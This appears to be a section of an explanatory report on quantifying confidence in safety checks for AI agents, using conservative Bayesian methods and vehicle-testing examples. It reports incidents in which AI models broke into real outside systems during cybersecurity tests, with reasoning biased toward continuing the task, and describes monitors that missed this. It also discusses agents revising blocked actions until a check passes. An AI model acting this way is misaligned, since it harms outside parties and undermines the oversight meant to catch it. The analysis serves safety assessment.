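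An independent argument can reduce this doubt. Physicists who studied whether a collider could create a dangerous black hole used three arguments, each covering the case in which the earlier ones fail. Any such black hole should evaporate. If it didn't, it should also be unable to lose its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced black holes of that kind that did visible damage. If that were also wrong, the survival of old, dense stars would rule out rapid growth. In the example of the old backups, the restriction described earlier on the agent's account could serve as a second argument.

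Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the original estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million. Their correction raised the estimate by a factor of 1,000, and 90% doubt about the correction only reduces that increase to a factor of 100. For the same reason, a 10% chance that the check is uninformative limits how much a pass can raise confidence.

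### Reasoning from partial beliefs

A figure such as the 10% doubt is usually a rough judgment. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety, and propose that experts state how confident they are in it. Suppose developers are 90% confident that their check's miss rate is at most 1%, but can't say what it is if they are wrong. In the worst case, the miss rate is exactly 1% if they are right and 100% if they are wrong. The expected miss rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%, and 10 percentage points of that come from the developers' doubt about the claim.

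Conservative Bayesian inference extends this to evidence from tests. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) uses it to combine evidence that a program is fault-free with evidence about how often it fails, so that any error in the prediction is pessimistic. Both kinds of evidence matter because a fault-free program stays safe however often people run it, while even a small chance of failure per run adds up over many runs. Similarly, if the administrator were 99% sure that some restriction made harm impossible, the chance of any harm over a thousand deletions would be at most 1%.

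The usual Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that people seldom have such detailed beliefs, so they fill the gaps with a convenient formula. When the data contain few or no failures, that formula can determine the result. Zhao and colleagues instead ask for a partial belief that the assessor can defend, consider every prior distribution that fits it, and use the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

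Their example is a self-driving car that should be at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The engineers aimed to make it a hundred times safer than that and are 90% confident that they succeeded. The most pessimistic prior that fits this belief puts 90% of the probability exactly at the engineers' goal and 10% just above the human rate, where a failure to meet the requirement is hardest to detect. With this prior, the car must drive 69 million miles without a fatal accident to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the engineers were only 10% confident beforehand, it would need 476 million miles. A classical calculation, which ignores prior beliefs, requires 275 million.

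The same method works for a check on an agent. Suppose developers aim for a miss rate of 1% and want to be 95% confident that it is at most 5%. If they start out 90% confident that they met the 1% target, the check has to catch 19 known harmful actions without a miss, but if they start out only 10% confident, it has to catch 125. The classical method, which ignores prior confidence, requires 59.

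Prior confidence therefore greatly reduces the testing needed, but it has to come from real evidence, such as the record of similar checks. Even then, no amount of driving without a fatality would justify a claim stricter than the engineers' own goal, because the partial belief doesn't support anything beyond that goal.

An administrator who knows only that the check catches 80% of harmful deletions on average can't assume that repeated runs will catch more. The check may always catch the same 80% and always miss the other 20%, in which case the 40 harmful deletions that pass the first run will pass every run. To rely on repetition, the administrator needs evidence about how the misses are distributed. One way to get it is to run the check several times on known harmful cases and count how many it misses every time.

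Moving to a new environment can also require a lot more evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suppose that the car moves to a second city after driving its 69 million miles in the first. If the company is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million miles there. If the company is only 80% sure, the car needs about 170 million, more than it needed in the first city, because the engineers' strong confidence in their goal applied only to the first city. A vendor's test results on its own servers may be similarly hard to transfer to a customer's.

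The prior that is most pessimistic about one quantity, such as the confidence that a car meets a target, can be too optimistic about another, such as the car's expected failure rate. Missing detail in the data can also make an assessment too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study safety monitors whose logs record that an error occurred but not whether it was a false alarm or a miss. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them conservatively. A company that logs its check's mistakes should therefore record false alarms and misses separately.

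Most of these calculations treat the tests as independent, as Bertolino and Strigini did. Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops a version that allows for correlated results and still gives a conservative bound on the probability of failure. That version better fits the case of someone who runs the same simulation five times.

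### One false premise behind many judgments

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the four incidents mentioned earlier, in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. There was no formal check in which a world model predicted what each action would do, but the incidents show how a single false premise can undermine every judgment about consequences that depends on it.

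The false premise that the surroundings were simulated came from the tests' instructions. If it had been true, attacking those surroundings would have harmed nobody. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. Asking it before each step whether the step could hurt anyone might have produced many reassuring answers, but they would all have depended on the same premise.

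In July, Anthropic first said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In its September assessment, it withdrew this explanation as too strong and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. The false belief therefore doesn't fully explain the attacks, and for Mythos 5 it may have been partly a rationalization.

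Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that nothing real was at stake. They caught the other incidents examined, and Anthropic's new real-time monitors, which can block actions, caught these behaviors reliably. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when researchers showed them individual results from the incident without the preceding context. When getting a second opinion, keeping the first model's conclusions from the second may therefore matter more than using a different model. A simulation check that receives the agent's plan and explanation, as SafePred's does, could inherit the agent's mistakes in this way.

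### When an agent revises an action until it passes

These figures all assume that the check's error rates were measured on the same kind of actions it later judges. That assumption fails if the agent revises blocked actions until one passes, as SafePred allows. A revision may remove the harm, or it may remove only whatever set off the alarm. Suppose the agent revises all 1,140 deletions that set off an alarm in the example, and all the new versions pass. If 40 of the 160 harmful ones are still harmful, the risk for a revised deletion is 40/1,140, or 3.5%, compared with 0.45% for one that passed the first time. A revised deletion that passed would then be more dangerous than an average deletion before any check. The 40 is invented, and a good revision process could leave far fewer, but error rates measured on unrevised actions can't show how many would remain. To find out, developers have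 to run agents through the whole cycle of blocking and revision and count how many of the actions that finally pass are harmful.
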